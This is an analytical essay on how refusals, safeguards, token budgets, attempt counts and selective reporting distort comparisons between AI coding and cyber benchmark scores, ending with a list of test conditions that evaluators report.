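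Two of the models, Codestral 2508 and Qwen3 Coder Next, are specialized for coding. Without a hint to write secure code, both were among the bottom four in each language. On C and C++, Codestral scored 0.680 and Qwen3 Coder Next scored 0.644, compared with 0.878 for the leader, GLM-5. Adding the hint raised the average score but reduced Codestral's to 0.608. Damie and colleagues suggest that coding-focused training may favor working code over safe code.

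This shows that specializing a model for coding doesn't guarantee good security judgment, but it isn't strong evidence that the specialization did harm. Codestral scored higher than Mistral Large (0.480), its developer's larger general model. As with the bug-fixing models that did poorly on CyberGym, there are no scores from before the specialization, so the two coding models' low ranks could be due to their size or general ability. General progress does seem to help, since scores rose from 0.752 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.808 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.864 for Opus 4.6.

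Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* that passing functional tests doesn't establish that code is secure. They propose reporting how often the code works, how often it is secure, and how often it is both. The joint figure is useful to someone who wants to use the code, but it would be a poor cyber score for studying whether cyber and coding scores rise together, because every joint success is also a coding success.

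### How much security work is programming

The overlap can be defended as realistic, because much security work is programming. Security engineers read unfamiliar code, debug crashes and write repairs. A cyber test without any of this might be easier to separate from coding but would be less like the job. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that models scored about 70% on security quizzes, but only 20–40% in contests where they attacked opponents' systems while defending their own. Removing the practical work could leave a test of what models know about security, which is a poor guide to what they can do.

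Some evidence suggests that CyberGym, a high-overlap test, can predict how well models find unknown flaws in real projects. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 open-source projects for such flaws. GPT-5, which scored higher than GPT-4.1 on CyberGym when it could think at length, found 22 confirmed vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 found 7. The comparison covers only two models, so it can't establish a general pattern.

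Whether shared tasks are a problem for the correlation between coding and cyber scores depends on how the correlation is used. A forecaster can use coding scores to predict whether a new model will be good at security work even if the correlation comes entirely from shared tasks, provided that the real work contains those tasks in similar proportions. Such a correlation can't support the argument that hacking skill is a byproduct of coding skill, because that argument requires two different skills.

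The reply is also weaker for attacks than for defense. Attackers don't need to repair anything, so a cyber score based mainly on patching could misjudge the danger. *CyberGym-E2E* first tested four models, each in its own company's coding product. Of these, GPT-5.2-Codex had the lowest patching score, 58.5%, but the highest discovery score, 30.2%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

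## Refusals, token budgets and selective reporting

A model can also score badly on a cyber test because it refuses the task. Developers have little reason to block requests for bug fixes, but a request to break into a server can look the same whether it comes from a security tester or a criminal. Refusals therefore lower cyber scores much more than coding scores, and they affect some models more than others.

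### Refusals in cyber tests

Two kinds of safeguard cause refusals. System-level safeguards are filters outside the model, which a developer can switch off for an evaluator. Model-level safeguards are trained into the model, so they remain when the filters are off. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2-Codex safety training meant to limit help with ready-to-use attacks while still supporting authorized security work.

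CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their filters off but their model-level safeguards on. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber restrictions in OpenAI's public product. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives token budgets and numbers of runs but doesn't mention safeguards.

An evaluator without special access has to test the public version of a model, where filters can greatly lower the cyber score. Anthropic's filters cut Opus 4.7's CyberGym score from 73.1% to 7.1%. A leaderboard that tested the public version would therefore show a high coding score next to a very low cyber score.

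Suppose four models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on coding, and would score 30, 40, 50 and 60 on cyber if they attempted every task. The correlation is 1. If filters block 60% of the cyber tasks for the two strongest models, their cyber scores fall to 20 and 24, and the correlation becomes −0.56.

Refusals can also create a correlation. Suppose all four models are equally good at hacking and solve half of the tasks they attempt, but refuse 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the tasks. Their cyber scores would be 30, 35, 40 and 45, which correlate perfectly with their coding scores. This could happen if developers taught each new model to recognize legitimate security work more reliably.

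A change in safeguards can also distort a trend. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI launched as having "High" cyber capability, which activated additional safeguards. Scores from the public products could therefore have made OpenAI's cyber progress appear to stall just as its models became more capable.

Switching off the filters makes closed models more comparable with open-weight ones, though refusals by the models themselves could still lower either group's scores. GLM-5.2's low ExploitBench score probably reflects its ability rather than refusals. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in a separate check on 10 ExploitBench tasks.

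### Whether extra tokens help cyber scores more

In Lyptus's study of cyber time horizons, GPT-5.3 Codex had a longer horizon when it was given more tokens. Its 50% horizon was 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens per task and, according to The Decoder, 10.5 hours with 10 million.

Some of that increase may have come from giving the model a second attempt. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran the tasks the model had failed, using the higher budget. If Lyptus kept the original successes, the reruns could raise the score by chance but could not lower it.

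METR's logistic curve gives an idea of how large this effect could be. To have a 50% chance of at least one success in two independent attempts, a model needs only a 29.3% chance on each. If success falls off with task length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the horizon grows by a factor of

(0.707 / 0.293)^(1/0.82) = 2.9

A second attempt could raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 9 without extra tokens. The real effect was probably smaller, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

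AISI's *More compute, more capability* is better evidence that the tokens themselves help. It estimates how the 80% horizon changes with the token budget, counting only the successes a model achieves within that budget. For the best current models, the horizon is roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation if the suite hasn't changed since May, when its longest task took 12 hours.

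AISI deliberately kept the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and because success rates without a limit were too high to calculate a horizon.

Extra tokens also helped on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was still improving at 100 million, the highest budget AISI tried. AISI tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only up to 10 million, so comparing each model's highest score would overstate the progress since those two models.

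McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on coding in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models on coding, math and medical tests with unusually large token budgets and compared the results with AISI's existing cyber data. The table combines their coding results with the cyber results above.

| Test | Change in token budget | Change in result |
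|---|---|---|
| Lyptus tasks (cyber) | 2 million to 10 million | Horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours |
| AISI self-contained tasks (cyber) | 2.5 million to 50 million | Horizon from about 2 to 14 hours |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 16 million to 30 million | +0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (coding) | 7.3 million to 10 million | +1.3 points |

The seemingly tiny coding gains came from token budgets that started much higher and rose much less than those for the cyber tasks. The budget for AISI's cyber tasks grew 20-fold, while the SWE-bench Pro budget less than doubled. AISI found that performance on these two coding tests improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

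It is fairer to compare whether scores were still rising at the highest token budget. All ten models were still improving on AISI's cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million. On SWE-bench Pro, a bug-fixing test, only some models had leveled off by 30 million. Extra tokens therefore probably help cyber scores more than bug-fixing scores once the budget is in the tens of millions, but Terminal-Bench scores don't clearly respond differently from cyber scores. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the effect of extra tokens depends more on whether a task lets the model keep searching, checking and revising than on the task's subject.

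AISI found a similar pattern when it compared 211 software tasks with 78 cyber tasks. In both fields, the fewest tokens any model needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it will lower scores more on whichever test has longer tasks.

The token budget also affects how fast cyber ability seems to grow, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Among models from the past year, AISI's cyber trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applied to AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, this would give about 2.9 months. Cyber ability would then appear to grow faster than software ability, rather than slightly slower, since the software doubling time was 4.2 months. A larger budget might also speed up the software trend, although AISI noted in *Evidence for inference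 scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier article with Irregular, that METR's results suggest the gains from very large budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

CAISI's limits of half a million to a million tokens per task look low beside AISI's, but CAISI uses weighted tokens. Text that the model writes counts in full, new text that it reads counts at 23%, and everything it reads, including earlier text that it rereads at each turn, counts at a further 2%. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and rereads so much that its total input is 30 million. The weighted total is

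200,000 + 92,000 + 600,000 = 892,000

The million-token limit on the CTF tasks and PortBench could therefore allow as much work as a limit of 30 million ordinary tokens. It may still constrain the CTF tasks more than PortBench if solving a puzzle takes more exploration than porting a program. CAISI published results for only one budget per test, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

### Attempts and scoring rules

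Evaluators can also get very different scores from the same runs by counting attempts differently. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The chance that k attempts drawn at random from those 10 include at least one success is

1 − C(7, k) / C(10, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% |
| pass@3 | 71% |
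| pass@5 | 92% |
| pass@10 | 100% |

The number of attempts can also change how models compare. A model that always solves the same 30% of tasks and a model that has a 30% chance on every task both have a pass@1 of 30%. At pass@12, the first still scores 30%, but the second scores 98.6%. If an evaluator measured cyber at pass@12 and coding at pass@1, the second model would seem much better at hacking than at coding.

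Cyber tests should arguably allow more attempts than coding tests, because an attacker usually knows when an exploit has worked and can keep trying until one does, whereas a programmer with twelve proposed repairs may not know which is correct. Best-of-many scoring is a better match for ordinary coding work because the evaluator has to choose one answer without seeing the answer key. The resulting score is usually between pass@1 and pass@k.

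Scores also depend on how many answers a model can submit and whether it gets feedback on them. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit several answers within one run raised their success rate on SWE-bench Pro by 14.4 points, far more than the 0.3 points from extra tokens. The gain was 16.0 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 12.7 when they weren't. AISI's cyber data covers only runs with such feedback, so comparing it with a coding test that allows one submission would favor the cyber scores.

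Small scoring choices can have even larger effects on tests of security knowledge. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight of these tests, with 48,662 questions, then reran them with standardized instructions, output limits and scoring rules. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one test. The rank correlation between the original and standardized results was −0.47 on one test, 0.03 on another and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six.

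Some of the errors came from how the tests were run or graded and had nothing to do with security. One test limited answers to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed and the model scored 0.3%. With the limit at 16, it scored 81.4%. On another test, Gemma-4 gave only two answers that the grading program could read. Both were correct, and the program ignored the other 998, so the model scored 100% instead of 0.2%.

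The way an evaluator counts refusals can also change a model's score. A model that refuses 80 of 100 tasks and solves 15 of the other 20 scores 15% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the evaluator excludes them.

These errors usually weaken a correlation. If they are unrelated to coding ability, the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by the correlation between the flawed and correct cyber scores. For example, if the flawed scores correlated at 0.5 with the correct ones, a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as 0.4. Berriche and colleagues don't claim that their standardized scores are the correct ones, and they tested only question-and-answer tasks. A CTF task avoids many of the problems they found because a program can compare the submitted flag with the real one.

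### Scores that developers don't publish

Developers choose which tests to run and which results to announce. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, but CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results.

The choice of tests made a large difference to how V4 Pro compared with Opus 4.6. V4 Pro scored slightly higher on all three of CAISI's math tests. It was clearly behind on three tests that DeepSeek's report didn't include: PortBench, the CTF tasks and a set of abstract puzzles, on which it scored 46% to Opus 4.6's 63%. CAISI has never released PortBench, so DeepSeek can't have left it out to hide a bad result.

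Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, so a correlation based on developers' announcements would have left the model out. Including it would probably have weakened the correlation, because GLM-5.2 came close to Opus 4.8 in Z.ai's coding results but was far behind it on ExploitBench. There is no evidence that Z.ai ran cyber tests and withheld the results.

Omissions like this can produce a correlation where none exists. Suppose equal numbers of models are good at both coding and cyber, good only at coding, good only at cyber, and good at neither, so the correlation between the two skills is zero. If the developers of the models that are good only at coding don't publish cyber scores, the correlation across the remaining three groups is 0.5.

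Missing scores can also hide a correlation. In CAISI's results for seven models from early 2026, SWE-bench Verified and the CTF tasks correlate at 0.75. If the three models with the lowest CTF scores had no published cyber results, the correlation among the other four would be 0.19, because those four differ much less in coding ability. With PortBench as the coding test, the correlation would stay at 0.97. The direction of the bias depends on which scores are missing, so an analyst can't correct for it without knowing why they are missing. Estimating the missing scores from a model's other scores doesn't help, because doing so assumes the link the analyst wants to test.

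### The minimum that developers should report

Developers and evaluators also often leave out test conditions. For the tests they studied, McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 published sources, including system cards, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of attempts per task.

To make a cyber score comparable with a coding score, a developer or evaluator would need to report at least the following:

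1. *The exact version of the model*, which should be the same for both tests. AISI's first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later saw a newer version complete it in 6 of 10. That difference could be chance, but the newer version also solved a second range that the first could not.
2. *The safeguards and refusals.* This means stating which filters were on, how many tasks the model refused or passed to a weaker model, and whether those tasks counted as failures.
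3. *The limits on tokens, turns, time and cost*, with scores at two or more budgets. If a score is still rising at the highest budget, readers can treat it as a minimum.
4. *The scaffold and the attempts.* The report should give the success rate per attempt for both tests, even if it also gives pass@12, and say whether the model learned that an answer was wrong.
5. *Every test on a list fixed in advance*, including those with disappointing results and those that the developer did not run.
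6. *Results for each task, with the scoring program.* Other researchers could then remove overlapping tasks, count refusals differently or recalculate the score for a smaller budget.

Running models at large token budgets isn't prohibitively expensive. AISI paid about $10 per run on average, and never more than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its self-contained cyber suite would cost about $3,550 per model.
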